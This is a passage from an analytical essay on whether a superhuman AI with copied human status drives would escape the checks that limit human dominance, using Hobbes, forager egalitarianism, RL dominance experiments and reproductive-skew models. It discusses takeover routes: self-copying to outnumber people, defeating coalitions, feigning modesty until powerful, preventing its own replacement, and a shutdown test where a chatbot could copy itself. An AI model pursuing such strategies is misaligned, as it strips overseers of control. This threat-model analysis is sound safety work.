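Pinker and Russell disagree about what a machine would do, but both assume it lacks human social instincts. Pinker describes a system that is "designed rather than evolved", and Russell stresses that his robot has no built-in emotions. Byrnes's social-instinct AGI is designed but has evolved motives, because its designers copy them from people. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper about natural selection and AI, describes optimists who would fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy but not one made by humans. An AI with a faithful copy of human drives would be made by humans but would still have the kind of evolved drives these optimists fear in an alien.

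Because of how this design is built, "machines lack the desire to dominate" therefore does not follow from "machines did not evolve". LeCun also argued in the 2019 debate that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and offered the orangutan's lack of interest in domination as evidence. The evidence is poor, for the reason given earlier. But if he is right, a copied status drive should worry people more than the coffee robot's instrumental subgoals, because the status drive would be hardwired.

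His better answer is that engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, whereas parents and courts can only influence a person from outside. Designers could copy human drives and leave out the ones they dislike, as Byrnes intends to do with the lust for power. But Byrnes would keep the pleasure in approval, so if someone builds such an agent, the status motive most likely to remain is a wish for admiration.

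The table compares power wanted as a means with admiration and submission wanted for their own sake. Its entries follow from what the motives are, not from experiments.

| | Power as a means | Admiration for its own sake | Submission for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What satisfies it? | Enough control to reach some other goal | Signs that others think well of the agent | Signs that others fear it or give way |
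| Is it zero-sum? | Only where others need the same resources | Only if the agent must be admired more than others | Yes, in each encounter, since somebody has to yield |
| Does it need a living audience? | No | Yes, or a convincing substitute | Yes, or a convincing substitute |
| Does security or payment end it? | It can, if the goal is limited | No, since payment buys praise but not admiration | No, since a rich and safe agent can still enjoy it |
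| Does it reward humiliating people? | Only when humiliation is useful | Usually not, unless it lowers a rival | Yes |

### An agent that already has everything it needs

Suppose a superhuman agent has to design a solar cell that meets a fixed standard. It owns a laboratory and a power station and has all the materials it could use, and nobody can switch it off. The council of a nearby town passes a motion calling the agent a menace.

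If the agent wants power only as a means, it loses nothing from the motion and keeps working. It would not care whether the councillors insulted it daily or apologised.

An agent that also wants admiration has lost some of it, and more materials won't make up for that. To win it back, the agent might mend the town's roads or secretly feed the councillors false reports of how much good it has done. If it enjoys submission instead, it will want the councillors to withdraw the motion, preferably in public and visibly afraid. A grovelling apology would please it, but it might ask for another the next day. It would also have a reason to stop the councillors from moving away, whereas an agent that only wants solar cells would have little reason to care if they left.

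This makes the agent without a status drive look harmless, but that depends on how its designers worded the task. If they had asked for as many solar cells as possible, no amount of land would be enough and the town would be in the way. Even the fixed standard may not protect the town, because the agent can never be quite certain that the council won't find a way to interfere, and one more precaution always improves the odds slightly. Gallow's finding that rational agents lean towards leaving less to chance suggests that the agent might keep taking precautions. Each new precaution might add almost nothing, however, so Sharadin's question about what counts as promoting a goal also matters.

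A humanlike agent would have these instrumental reasons to survive and gain resources in addition to its social ones. It must continue to exist to be admired, and more resources would help it impress or frighten people. Removing its need for resources would leave its status drive intact, and it would still have the coffee robot's reasons if the status drive were removed instead.

It is less clear whether the status drive would last. On Gallow's account, a rational agent would tend to protect its desires, including a craving for applause. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues instead that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent that could rewrite itself might give up the craving without being irrational.

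### Pecking orders without a status drive

An agent can also end up with a rank it never wanted. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of six small neural networks played Chicken, a relative of the Hawk–Dove game. In each round the researchers paired the agents at random, and each agent saw only its opponent's number before choosing hawk or dove. A hawk that met a dove got 5 points, and the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. The agents learned by trial and error to raise their own scores, and no points depended on rank.

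In a typical group, each agent settled into playing hawk against some of the others and dove against the rest. Which agent became dominant was arbitrary. With six agents there are 32,768 possible patterns of who dominates whom, and 300 separately trained groups produced 248 of them. Only 17 of those contained a loop, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

The agents could form a dominance order only because they could tell one another apart. As Rachum and colleagues replaced more of the numbers identifying opponents with random ones, the dominance relations weakened. An order could also outlast the agents that formed it. When the researchers put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers mostly recreated the old order among themselves. A median of 80% of their relations matched the original, where chance would give about half. An agent that played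 hawk against a superior usually lost 10 points instead of 2, so superiors in effect punished disobedience without needing to care about obedience.

The game's rewards favored a pecking order. Two agents that always shared would get nothing, while a pair with a settled order gained 3 points between them. A game that rewarded sharing more might have produced less hierarchy. The comparison with real animals is also weak. Ties in rank fall in similar places among the agents and among mice, but Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate that made the two look most alike.

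The experiment is still a clear example of a rank order without a drive for rank. Applying that result to an advanced agent requires only the modest assumption that it learns from rewards and repeatedly meets others it can recognise, in situations where both sides lose by fighting. Many agents working for different companies could meet those conditions, but a superhuman agent facing humans would not, because it would lose almost nothing by playing hawk.

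Rachum and colleagues suggest extending the work to groups of language models. A dominance hierarchy among language models would be harder to interpret, because they learn from text full of bosses and subordinates and might just be imitating it.

### What behaviour can reveal about motive

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes how easily people can misread a machine's motives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told a story about a chatbot facing shutdown and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." In the test, the chatbot had orders to promote renewable energy no matter what, and researchers gave it an email saying that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. An agent that didn't care whether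 it survived could still copy itself, either to obey its orders or to continue the story the email had begun. When the magazine asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, Hinton himself explained survival as a subgoal that any sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt.

An agent might seek rank for any of the same reasons. A better test is to change what it gains from rank. Researchers could stop giving high-ranking agents extra resources and see whether they still compete, offer an agent a large reward for accepting a lower rank, or remove the audience. An agent that wants power as a means should lose interest in rank once rank is useless, while one that wants admiration or submission should lose interest when nobody is there to give it.

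Each result has other explanations. An agent might defend a useless rank because a reputation for never backing down could be useful later, or because it learned the habit when rank was useful and had not yet unlearned it. It could even come to want rank for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. An agent that recognised the test could also accept a lower rank and wait for a better opportunity.

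The designers can read the reward function they wrote, which gives them evidence that observers of humans lack. Rachum and colleagues might have suspected a taste for bullying if they had looked only at their agents' behaviour, but they knew that the agents earned points only from the game. The check would be harder for an agent with a copied human brain circuit. On Byrnes's account, these circuits respond to how other people seem to feel, so the reward function might make the agent crave status without containing a term for it.

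## What keeps human status competition within bounds

A surgeon who craves admiration treats his patients well partly because colleagues, rivals and courts could punish him if he didn't. People checked ambitious hunters, chiefs and kings in similar ways long before there were courts. Each of these checks depends on some fact about humans that might not be true of a superhuman agent.

### Everyone has to sleep

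Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because, although some are plainly stronger or quicker-witted than others, even the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". A strong man can still be poisoned or attacked in his sleep. Hobbes thought that minds were even more equal than bodies, leaving aside science, which few people master, because practical wisdom comes mostly from experience, which people gain about equally over time.

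In Hobbes's account, this equality leads to conflict. Two men who want the same field can both hope to get it, so they become enemies. Neither trusts the other, so each has a reason to strike first and to go on mastering people "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". No man is strong enough to reach that point alone. The fighting stops only when people live under a common power that can frighten them all, and such a power is possible because nobody is too strong for it to punish.

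A superhuman agent could defeat its rivals permanently. It would also have little reason to accept Hobbes's solution, in which people give up the right to take whatever they can in exchange for security, because it would already be secure. Hobbes adds that promises get their strength only from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", so on his account the agent's promise to behave would be worthless once the agent could break it without consequences.

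Hobbes supports his view of people with everyday observations, such as that they lock their chests even in their own houses. His claim that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, is hard to dispute for creatures with one body each. But an agent running on computers in several countries would never sleep, and no one could kill it by attacking it in one place.

### Followers who dominate their leader

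Hobbes mentions confederacy in passing, but anthropologists have made much more of it. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Christopher Boehm (1993) asked why men in many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people live more or less as political equals, when other African apes and people in kingdoms have bosses. Earlier explanations relied on circumstances that level people automatically. Nomads can't carry much wealth, for example, and a rich herder may lose his cattle in a bad year. Boehm objected that many egalitarian peoples are neither nomads nor herders. He concluded that members of these societies deliberately keep their leaders weak, so that the followers dominate the leader. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

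The mildest methods are criticism and ridicule. If a man keeps trying to dominate the others, they may ostracise him, and as a last resort they may kill him. Extracts from Boehm's article on the P2P Foundation's website include several such cases. The !Kung of southern Africa have executed men they considered extremely aggressive. The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him to another group's vengeance party. Boehm notes that a whole community can do this easily when the man has no bodyguards. He left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who kill supposed sorcerers, because the anthropologist who studied them doubted that they consciously targeted aggressive people.

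Zeng and colleagues, drawing on Boehm and the primatologist Richard Wrangham, explain why such killings are easier for humans than for other apes. Language lets weaker people plan an attack together, and poisoned arrows and ambushes make the attack less dangerous for them. Other apes sometimes gang up to reduce a superior's advantage, but according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, these coalitions are typically small and short-lived.

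Joining an attack on a bully is still risky, so it isn't obvious why a bystander would do it. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, explains this with a mathematical model in which strong individuals take resources from weak ones and so leave more offspring. Natural selection favours those who leave more offspring than their neighbours, so a successful theft puts even bystanders who lose no food at a disadvantage. Everyone but the bully therefore gains a little when the theft fails, especially in small groups, where one bully's offspring make up more of the next generation. An inborn urge to help the victim can then spread if coalitions are very effective against bullies.

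Bystanders may not even need that urge. In the simulations in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017), purely selfish individuals become egalitarian once they have the language to organise against dominant ones. Both models explain how a group could restrain its bullies without being unusually kind, though neither can establish what happened in prehistory.

Gavrilets's result depends on coalitions being effective, and a superhuman agent would make them ineffective. People would still have whatever urge they inherited to help the agent's victims, but acting on it would only get them hurt. The agent might also overhear their plans, or pay some of them not to take part.

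### Are foragers really equal?

Some critics think anthropologists have exaggerated the equality of these societies. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) shows that supposedly egalitarian peoples are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, gender, land and number of children. It proposes calling a society egalitarian if most of its members can secure their own food, status and autonomy. On this definition, people can resist a bully simply because they don't want anyone to boss them about.

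Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* describes an experiment in which Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and colleagues asked 117 Hadza adults in Tanzania to divide banana chips between themselves and an unnamed person from their camp. The researchers interviewed participants privately, away from camp, and told them their choices would be anonymous. When participants started with more chips than the other person, only 40.9% gave any away. According to PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, the researchers concluded that food ends up evenly spread mainly because people who have less either demand it or take it.

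The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow make a more radical criticism. They doubt that "egalitarian society" has a clear meaning, and they point to foragers with marked hierarchies, some known from archaeology. Singh and Glowacki add that today's foragers often live on poor land and trade with farmers, so these groups may be a bad guide to the distant past. Stibbard-Hawkes thinks Graeber and Wengrow go too far in dismissing the idea of egalitarian societies.

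Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, looked for common practices in 666 observations of four African forager peoples. In the three groups that mostly live from day to day, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who tried to rise above the rest. The fourth group, which invests more labour in future returns, used fewer methods of levelling. The choice of groups limits how far these findings apply to foragers in general. The researchers chose African groups partly because earlier work rated them among the most egalitarian, and an initial search of records from around the world had turned up more hierarchy than equality.

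The evidence supports a narrower version of Boehm's claim, that ordinary people can band together against a man who tries to dominate them and that in some societies they do so regularly. It doesn't support the stronger claim that humans lived this way through most of prehistory. People can do this without being equal in wealth or valuing equality in general. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Are Humans Egalitarian?* that people took part in these practices mainly for reasons other than valuing equality, and that each practice reduces only a few kinds of inequality.

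Many of the hierarchical foragers stayed in one place and stored food, and a man who controls a storehouse can reward supporters and refuse to feed opponents. An agent that controlled factories and power stations would have more in common with him than with a Hadza hunter.

### Counting heads

Suppose that fighting strength simply adds up. Then n people, each of strength 1, defeat a single rival of strength s only when

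n > s

In a band of 30 adults, a domineering man has 29 potential opponents. If he is three times as strong as anyone else, any four of them can beat him. To hold down all 29 by himself, he would have to be at least 29 times as strong as each of them, and no human is.

A man who wants to dominate a band of 30 could try to recruit followers. If his strength is s times the average and k of the other 29 join him, he wins when s + k > 29 − k. A man of average strength needs 15 followers, and a man three times as strong still needs 14. Either way, about half the band must support him, and he must keep satisfying their wishes.

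An agent that can run copies of itself could add strength without persuading anyone to join it. If each copy were s times as strong as one adult, n adults would defeat m copies only if n > ms. Thirty-one copies, each as strong as one adult, would outweigh a band of 30 adults. If the agent started with 1,000 such copies, they would outnumber 8 billion people after 23 doublings. This comparison overstates human strength, because 8 billion people have never agreed to fight on the same side.

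Counting copies is crude in other ways. Each copy needs a computer and electricity, so the agent can double its numbers only as fast as it can get more of both. A copy that designs excellent circuits might be useless at guarding a bridge.

A group may be stronger than the sum of its members' individual strengths, because people who fight together can surround an opponent or take turns sleeping. Zeng and colleagues list such synergy among the conditions that favour coalitions against the strong. If a group's strength grew with the square of its numbers, 29 people could defeat one rival 800 times as strong as any of them. But copies of an agent could also surround people and take turns.

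A status drive might also set the copies against one another. If each wanted admiration only for itself, the agent would have created its own closest competitors. The sum above assumes that all the copies cooperate.

### Leaving, and refusing to serve

People who can't beat a bully can sometimes leave him. Zeng and colleagues describe how foragers marry outside their own band, exchange gifts with partners elsewhere and meet other bands at rituals, so they usually have somewhere to go. A weaker party's outside option is what it would get by leaving or refusing to cooperate, and a good one limits how badly a stronger party can treat it. Biologists have modeled this limit in animal groups.

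The possibility of leaving restrains a bully only if the person has somewhere else to go and the bully loses something when she leaves. A hunter whose band deserts him loses companions and help with the hunt. A superhuman agent might be able to reach people wherever they went, and if it wanted only materials, it might prefer that they leave. If it wanted admiration, people could withhold it, which would give them some bargaining power unless the agent could stop them from leaving or find other admirers.

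Rulers also need people to work and fight for them. A king can seize a farmer's grain, but he can't plough every field or guard himself while he sleeps. Hobbes observes that although kings are always armed against one another, they protect their subjects' industry, which spares those subjects the misery of a war of all against all. Subordinates have power when they provide something that nobody can force out of them, which Zeng and colleagues call "leverage". Studies of apes suggest that leverage makes hierarchies less steep.

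This limit is weaker when the stronger party can compel the service. Slave owners needed labour and got it with whips, so their need gave them a reason to keep slaves alive and working but did not make them kind. Workers have more leverage when the work takes skill or willingness that a guard can't easily check.

An artificial agent could be superhuman and still need people for a while. It might be certain to win a fight with the staff of a power station but have no machines that could run the station afterwards. The staff would then have leverage, at least for work that the agent couldn't frighten or trick them into doing. They would lose that leverage once the agent had machines that could mine materials and build and repair other machines.

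### Waiting for the tyrant to die

A strong man weakens with age, and his subjects can sometimes wait for that to happen. In parts of New Guinea, a "big man" held power through his success in exchanging wealth, and Boehm cites research on how such careers inevitably rise and fall. Foragers seldom choose leaders by descent, according to Thomson and colleagues, and they have little property to pass on, so a successful man's children don't start far ahead of others. Inheritance lets kingdoms avoid part of this limit, though a conqueror still can't leave his son his experience or talent.

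Ageing restrains a ruler because he has one body and can't copy what he knows. Software doesn't have this limit because a computer can store an agent's memories and skills and run them on newer machines. Engineers do replace old programs with better ones, but a superhuman agent could presumably stop them or arrange for its successor to share its goals.

### The argument in four steps

These limits are the basis of the main argument for expecting trouble from a superhuman agent with a drive for status:

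1. Other people and outside circumstances, more than conscience, keep human status-seeking within bounds.
2. These outside limits work because no person is more powerful than everyone else put together.
3. A superhuman agent would have no rivals of comparable power.
4. Therefore the outside limits would not restrain a superhuman agent that sought status.

The conclusion applies only if somebody gives the agent a status drive. It also doesn't establish how the agent would use its freedom. An agent that nobody could punish might still win admiration through useful work, such as repairing roads.

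The second premise is too broad, because old age weakens even a ruler who has no rivals and so doesn't work through comparable power. The argument survives this objection, since software can escape ageing for a different reason. Leverage is harder to answer. A weaker person can have leverage over a stronger one who wants something that force can't produce, such as sincere admiration. If an agent wants such admiration, the argument also needs the premise that the agent could manipulate people into admiring it or make do with a substitute.

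### Rivals made of software

A superhuman agent might have equals among other artificial agents. Ten equally strong agents could restrain one another much as Boehm describes, with nine ready to unite against any one that became too domineering. In that case the third premise would be false.

Humans might gain little from agents keeping one another in check. Boehm set out to explain equality among adult men, and Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden include gender in their list of inequalities. Men who stop one another from becoming dominant may still dominate women, since a coalition of equals mainly protects its own members. Ten agents could likewise stop one another from taking over and still leave people with no say in anything. The agents might also fight one another. Hobbes's kings spared their subjects the worst effects of their rivalry partly because they depended on their subjects' work,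 but the agents might not depend on human work. Rival agents would protect people more reliably if some of them cared about people, or if people could reward the agents that treated them well.

### A slow rise

The third premise could also become true only after a long time. If an agent's strength doubled every year, the 23 doublings in the earlier calculation would take 23 years, and people could discover a dangerous craving for status while they were still able to remove it. If it doubled every week, they would have less than six months.

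Zeng and colleagues report that foragers watch for small signs that a man may become a tyrant, such as giving orders or keeping too much meat, and punish them early. The same policy would make sense with a machine, but foragers have an advantage over engineers because they see one another every day, which makes ambition hard to hide. An agent that expected to gain power could act modestly until it no longer needed to, and even sincere modesty might fade as the agent kept learning. However, engineers can inspect a machine's reward function and test thousands of copies of the machine, which foragers can't do with a hunter.

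### Limits from inside

The first premise is the hardest to test, because people rarely escape outside limits altogether. Boehm's cases support it to some extent. If conscience were enough, no band would need to keep watch, and nobody would have had to kill the men whom ridicule failed to restrain. But those men were the worst cases, and most men never provoke their neighbours to violence. Some may be afraid and others may have no wish to dominate anyone, but both will behave in much the same way as long as their neighbours can fight back.

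The Hadza experiment reduced the fear of other people's reactions for a few minutes. Most participants who had more chips kept them all, which suggests that demands from others account for much of the sharing in camp. Yet about two in five gave some away, although nobody in camp would know. Some may have suspected that word would get out or wanted the interviewer to think well of them, and others may have thought it right to share. The stakes were a few banana chips, and the experiment measured generosity with food, not restraint in seeking rank, so it casts only modest doubt on the first premise.

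That doubt matters for a humanlike agent because its designers could try to copy whatever made those participants share. The outside limits would be much harder to copy because they depend on what other people can do to the agent, and no change to its motives would give people that power.

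## When unequal power makes animal hierarchies despotic

The biological models of how far an outside option protects a weaker animal mostly concern breeding. Clutton-Brock (1998) describes animal groups in which one female produces most or all of the young and the others rarely breed until they become dominant. In other groups, most adult females breed. Reproductive skew is how unequally group members share breeding, so the first kind of group has high skew.

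Sandra Vehrencamp gave the subject its mathematical foundation in *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983). She assumed that a dominant animal takes as large a share as it can without driving the others away. A wasp that gets nothing from a nest she helps build might do better to build her own, and the dominant loses a helper if she leaves. Reeve and Shen (2013) describe this limit on the dominant's share as the paper's central idea. A group should therefore stay fairly equal where leaving is easy, but it can become despotic where an animal that leaves will probably die.

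### The price of keeping a helper

Reeve, Emlen and Keller, in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies* (1998), set out the basic version for two animals, a dominant and a subordinate. It uses three numbers:

- k is the number of offspring the pair raise together, on a scale where the dominant alone would raise 1.
- x is the number the subordinate would raise alone, on the same scale. This is its outside option.
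- r is how closely the two are related. It is 0 for strangers and 1/2 for full siblings in most animals.

Relatives carry many of the same genes, so natural selection favours an animal that treats each of a relative's offspring as worth r of its own, where r is the relatedness between the two animals.

Let p be the subordinate's share of the young. If it stays, it has kp offspring of its own, and the dominant's k(1 − p) offspring count for r each. If it leaves, it has x offspring and the dominant has 1. Staying is at least as good as leaving when

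kp + rk(1 − p) ≥ x + r

The smallest share that satisfies this is

p = [x − r(k − 1)] / [k(1 − r)]

Biologists call this a concession model because a dominant animal with complete control over breeding concedes exactly this share. If the formula gives a negative number, the dominant animal concedes nothing.

When two unrelated animals raise 1.5 young together, a subordinate that could raise 0.45 alone gets 30% of the young. If it could raise only 0.15 alone, it gets 10%. If it could raise none alone, it gets none and still has no reason to leave.

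The 0.10 share of 1.5 is 0.15 offspring, the same number the subordinate would have had by itself. It would still get 0.15 if its help doubled or tripled the pair's output. A stranger gets only as much as it could get elsewhere, and the dominant gets the whole benefit of working together.

Relatives get an even smaller share of the breeding. A full sister who could raise 0.15 young alone would stay without breeding at all, because the extra nieces and nephews are worth more to her than the few young she gives up.

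### When the dominant does better alone

A dominant that pays a stranger enough to stay keeps k − x for itself, which has to be at least the 1 it could raise alone. If k is 1.1 and x is 0.3, it would keep only 0.8, so it should drive the other animal out or never let it in. The subordinate loses nothing by this, since the dominant could afford to offer it at most 0.1 and it can raise 0.3 elsewhere. Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, show that a stable partnership needs

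k ≥ 1 + x

however closely the two animals are related. Larger groups follow the same logic. According to *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding*, whenever a group raises more young than its members would separately, some unequal divisions still leave every member better off than it would be alone.

Eviction is much harsher when the subordinate has nowhere to go. Suppose x is 0 and the pair raise only 0.95, because the subordinate eats more than its help is worth. The dominant doesn't have to concede any offspring to keep it, but still gains 0.05 by throwing it out.

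All this assumes that the dominant decides who breeds. Johnstone and Cant (1999), in *Reproductive skew and the threat of eviction*, argued that models with this assumption can't give a complete theory of skew. A dominant bird, for instance, may be unable to stop another female from laying and able only to chase her away afterwards. The subordinate should then take just less than would make eviction worthwhile. With two strangers and a k of 1.5, the dominant will tolerate her until its own part falls to 1, so she can take 0.5, or a third of the young. She can take that much even if she could not survive alone, whereas if the dominant controlled breeding, she would then get nothing.

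A dominant animal can also be worse off after carrying out a threat of eviction. Nonacs and Hager give the example of male turkeys that display to females in pairs. The dominant male could chase off his partner, but he would then lose whatever extra matings the pair attracts.

### Buying peace and fighting for more

A subordinate might also fight the dominant for the nest. Reeve and colleagues call a share that prevents such a fight a peace incentive, as opposed to the staying incentive that prevents it from leaving. In the simplest case the fight is to the death and the winner goes on to raise 1 alone. A stranger with a chance f of winning can expect f offspring from fighting, so the dominant has to offer

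p = f/k

When k is 1.5, a subordinate with a 30% chance of winning a fight needs a share of 0.20 not to fight. If x is 0.15, a share of 0.10 would be enough to keep it from leaving, so the dominant gives it the larger share. If its chance of winning were one in a thousand, the share needed to prevent a fight could be less than 0.1%.

Reeve and colleagues also modelled a struggle in which neither animal controls the outcome. In this tug-of-war, the dominant spends a fraction u of the pair's resources on getting a bigger share, and the subordinate spends v. Only the remaining 1 − u − v goes into raising young. For unrelated rivals the payoffs are

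dominant: (1 − u − v) × u/(u + bv)

subordinate: (1 − u − v) × bv/(u + bv)

where b, between 0 and 1, is the subordinate's efficiency in the struggle relative to the dominant's. Each animal chooses the effort that does best against the other's. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives u² = bv², so u is √b times v, and the dominant's share comes to

1/(1 + √b)

Equal rivals each get half. A subordinate that is a quarter as efficient as the dominant gets a third, and one that is a hundredth as efficient still gets 9%. One that is a millionth as efficient gets about 0.1%.

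The square root makes the weak look safer than they probably are. In this model, unrelated rivals always waste half their combined resources on the struggle, and the weaker one wastes more. When b is 1/100, the subordinate spends 45% of the pair's resources and the dominant spends less than 5%. Nonacs and Hager consider such predictions obviously inconsistent with how animals behave. They also show that many of the model's results can change if gains aren't proportional to effort. A dominant that could evict its rival wouldn't tolerate a subordinate that weak unless the pair could raise at least 2.2 times what the dominant raises alone.

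In a second version, the subordinate struggles as efficiently as the dominant but controls only part of the resources. If an unrelated subordinate controls less than a quarter of them, it puts all of its resources into the struggle, and its share of the young is the square root of the fraction it controls. It therefore gets 20% of the young if it controls 4% of the resources, and none if it controls no resources.

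Rufus Johnstone combined the two approaches in 2000. In his synthesis, as Nonacs and Hager describe it, each animal concedes the minimum that keeps the other in the partnership, and they struggle over the rest. With k at 1.5 and x at 0.15, a stranger would be sure of 10%, and the dominant would let it take up to 33%, ignoring what the struggle wastes. The stranger's share within that range would depend on its strength, so a very weak animal would get little more than 10%. The two approaches fit together awkwardly, because conceding a minimum share makes most sense if one animal has full control, while a struggle makes sense only if neither does. Nonacs and Hager doubt that the combined model always has a stable solution.

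### What happened when biologists looked

Researchers often test these models on wasps that lack separate queen and worker castes. *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models* gives the reasons: the groups are small, the dominant is nearly always on the nest, and any female could in principle breed on her own.

Early evidence favoured the concession model. Reeve and colleagues reviewed studies of the pukeko, a New Zealand bird that nests communally. Groups on the North Island consist of close relatives and have higher skew than groups of unrelated birds on the South Island, as the model predicts. Among dwarf mongooses, the few subordinates that bred were the ones least related to the dominants, and their share was close to the calculated minimum. *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* (Andrade, Miranda and colleagues, 2016)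 later reported that dominant females of one orchid bee control breeding but let their subordinates share in it.

Studies that followed many groups of the same species gave the theory less support. In some nests of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, one wasp lays all the eggs even though the nest contains unrelated females, which the theory predicts should stay only if they get a share of the reproduction. When researchers removed the dominant from such nests, a subordinate took over without a fight and laid as large a share of the eggs as her predecessor had.

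Meerkats don't fit well either. A genetic study found that relatedness made no detectable difference to how they shared breeding. Heavier subordinates got a larger share, which suggests that strength mattered. But older subordinates got a smaller share, even though they could probably have done better elsewhere than young ones.

The outside option is the part of the theory that matters most for people facing a superhuman agent, but its predictions have done poorly in tests. In one experiment, biologists gave subordinate cichlid fish an alternative by adding breeding pots to their aquarium, with no clear effect on how the fish shared breeding. White-winged choughs shared more equally after a severe drought, although the theory predicts less sharing when breeding alone becomes harder. However, the drought had also left coalitions of less closely related birds, which the theory predicts would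 share more. *Tug-of-war over reproduction in a cooperatively breeding cichlid* found that sharing depended instead on the dominant female's power to control the others. Females ate one another's eggs, and dominant females did so more effectively.

Nonacs and Hager collected 45 correlations within populations between reproductive skew and either relatedness or competitive ability, and only 11 were statistically significant. Of 18 correlations with group output or with what subordinates could get elsewhere, 3 were significant. Small studies often miss real effects, so these counts don't prove that the effects are absent. There is stronger evidence against the theory in three of the four studies that estimated what subordinates could get elsewhere, which found that they often accepted less. In one of these, *Reproductive skew in the polygynandrous acorn woodpecker* (Haydock and Koenig, 2002),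 some females seemed to have good reason to leave but stayed. The theory is better at predicting differences between species and between populations.

An animal might accept a poor share because it is waiting to inherit the nest, though by one estimate unrelated female paper wasps were unlikely to gain enough from waiting to make it worthwhile. It might also follow a rule of thumb, such as staying with its neighbours because they are usually its sisters. The results therefore count against the idea that animals keep adjusting their shares to fit each animal's alternatives. In several species the weaker animals got less than the supposed minimum, so the results don't suggest that dominants are more generous than the theory predicts.

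### Emperors and ordinary men

Human rulers have sometimes had far more power over their subjects than a dominant wasp has over her nestmates. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared societies by whether the people at the top could kill others arbitrarily without punishment. She found that men with this power tended to have more wives and concubines. The pattern fits Vehrencamp's idea, but these men were usually also rich and commanded soldiers, so the correlation can't show how much their subjects' lack of alternatives contributed.

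Robert Carneiro, another anthropologist, had addressed that question in 1970 with a theory about how the first states arose. Farmers who lost a war in a narrow valley on the coast of Peru had desert on either side, so they had to stay and pay tribute to the winners. In the Amazon, the losers could move away through the forest, and no comparable states arose there. Carneiro's explanation is that states arose where the losers couldn't leave, but a comparison of a few regions that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

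Most men have lived in much less unequal conditions than an emperor's subjects. In *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, Ross and colleagues (2023) compared many populations and found that surviving offspring were distributed less unevenly among men than among the males of most other mammals, although humans were still within the mammalian range. They linked this partly to monogamy, including laws and customs that enforce it, and to cooperation among men. Both limits depend on other people having the power to impose them.

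The number of children a ruler has is a poor measure of his power, since a modern dictator with two children may control the lives of 20 million people.

### If the share is what the agent leaves to people

The share in the concession formula doesn't have to consist of offspring. The dominant can also be a superhuman agent, and the subordinate the people who work with it. The agent could produce 1 without them, they could produce x without it, and p is the fraction of their joint output, k, that it leaves to them. People and software aren't relatives, so r is 0 and the smallest share that keeps people from leaving is x/k.

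The concession model fits this case better than its rivals. People could take a larger share for themselves, as in Johnstone and Cant's model, only if the agent couldn't stop them. A peace incentive would be tiny because people would have almost no chance of winning a fight. In a tug-of-war, their share would shrink towards zero as the agent became more efficient.

If people are useful but can't live out of the agent's reach, then x is 0 and they get nothing. A wasp with no share has no young, but she still eats. People with no resources would die and stop being useful, so the agent would have to leave them enough to live on. If they need 0.05 and their work raises output to 1.5, the agent feeds them and keeps 1.45, which is well above the 1 it could produce alone.

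People who add almost nothing face removal instead. If their work raises output only to 1.02 and they still need 0.05, the agent is left with 0.97 and would do better without them. If there were land the agent didn't want, the two could separate, like the animals with a k of 1.1. If the agent wanted all the land, removal would probably kill the people.

An agent has reason to keep useful people, but being more useful doesn't raise their share, because the agent need only match what they could get elsewhere. Better outside options would raise their share, but wouldn't give the agent a reason to keep people it has no use for. In the animal models, outside options depend on conditions such as the supply of nest sites. A superhuman agent might reduce people's options on purpose, for example by taking over the farmland they would need to live without it.

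Competition between agents could raise x. Reeve and colleagues mention a version of the theory in which dominants from different colonies bid for the same helper, and the helper gets a larger share the more it contributes. If two identical agents could each produce 1 alone and 1.5 with human help, each would gain by outbidding the other until people were getting nearly 0.5. But this would last only while the agents kept competing, and they might earn more by agreeing not to bid.

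The poor record of these models in wasps and meerkats weakens this argument less than one might expect. The models calculate what would most benefit a dominant that wanted as much as possible, and the tests check whether animals behave that way. A wasp may have no good way to tell a sister from a stranger, let alone estimate how many young either could raise alone. A superhuman agent could estimate such things far better, so it might follow the formula more closely than any animal does, if it wanted what the formula assumes.

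That proviso is the weakest premise. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, without limit, so a dominant animal loses by conceding anything. An artificial agent doesn't breed, and one with a limited goal, such as making the fixed-standard solar cell, might lose nothing by leaving a field to farmers. The comparison with animals would be closer if the agent wanted as much of something as possible, or used what it gained to make more copies of itself.

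The agent might also value people for themselves. In the formula, relatedness represents caring, but related subordinates get a smaller share because they also care about the dominant's young. Suppose instead that only the agent cares, and that it values each unit people have at 0.6 of a unit of its own. It still gains more by keeping a unit than by giving it away, so it still leaves people the minimum. But its concern affects whether it removes them. It now values the 0.05 they receive at 0.03, which raises its total from 0.97 to exactly 1, and with slightly more concern it would prefer to keep them.

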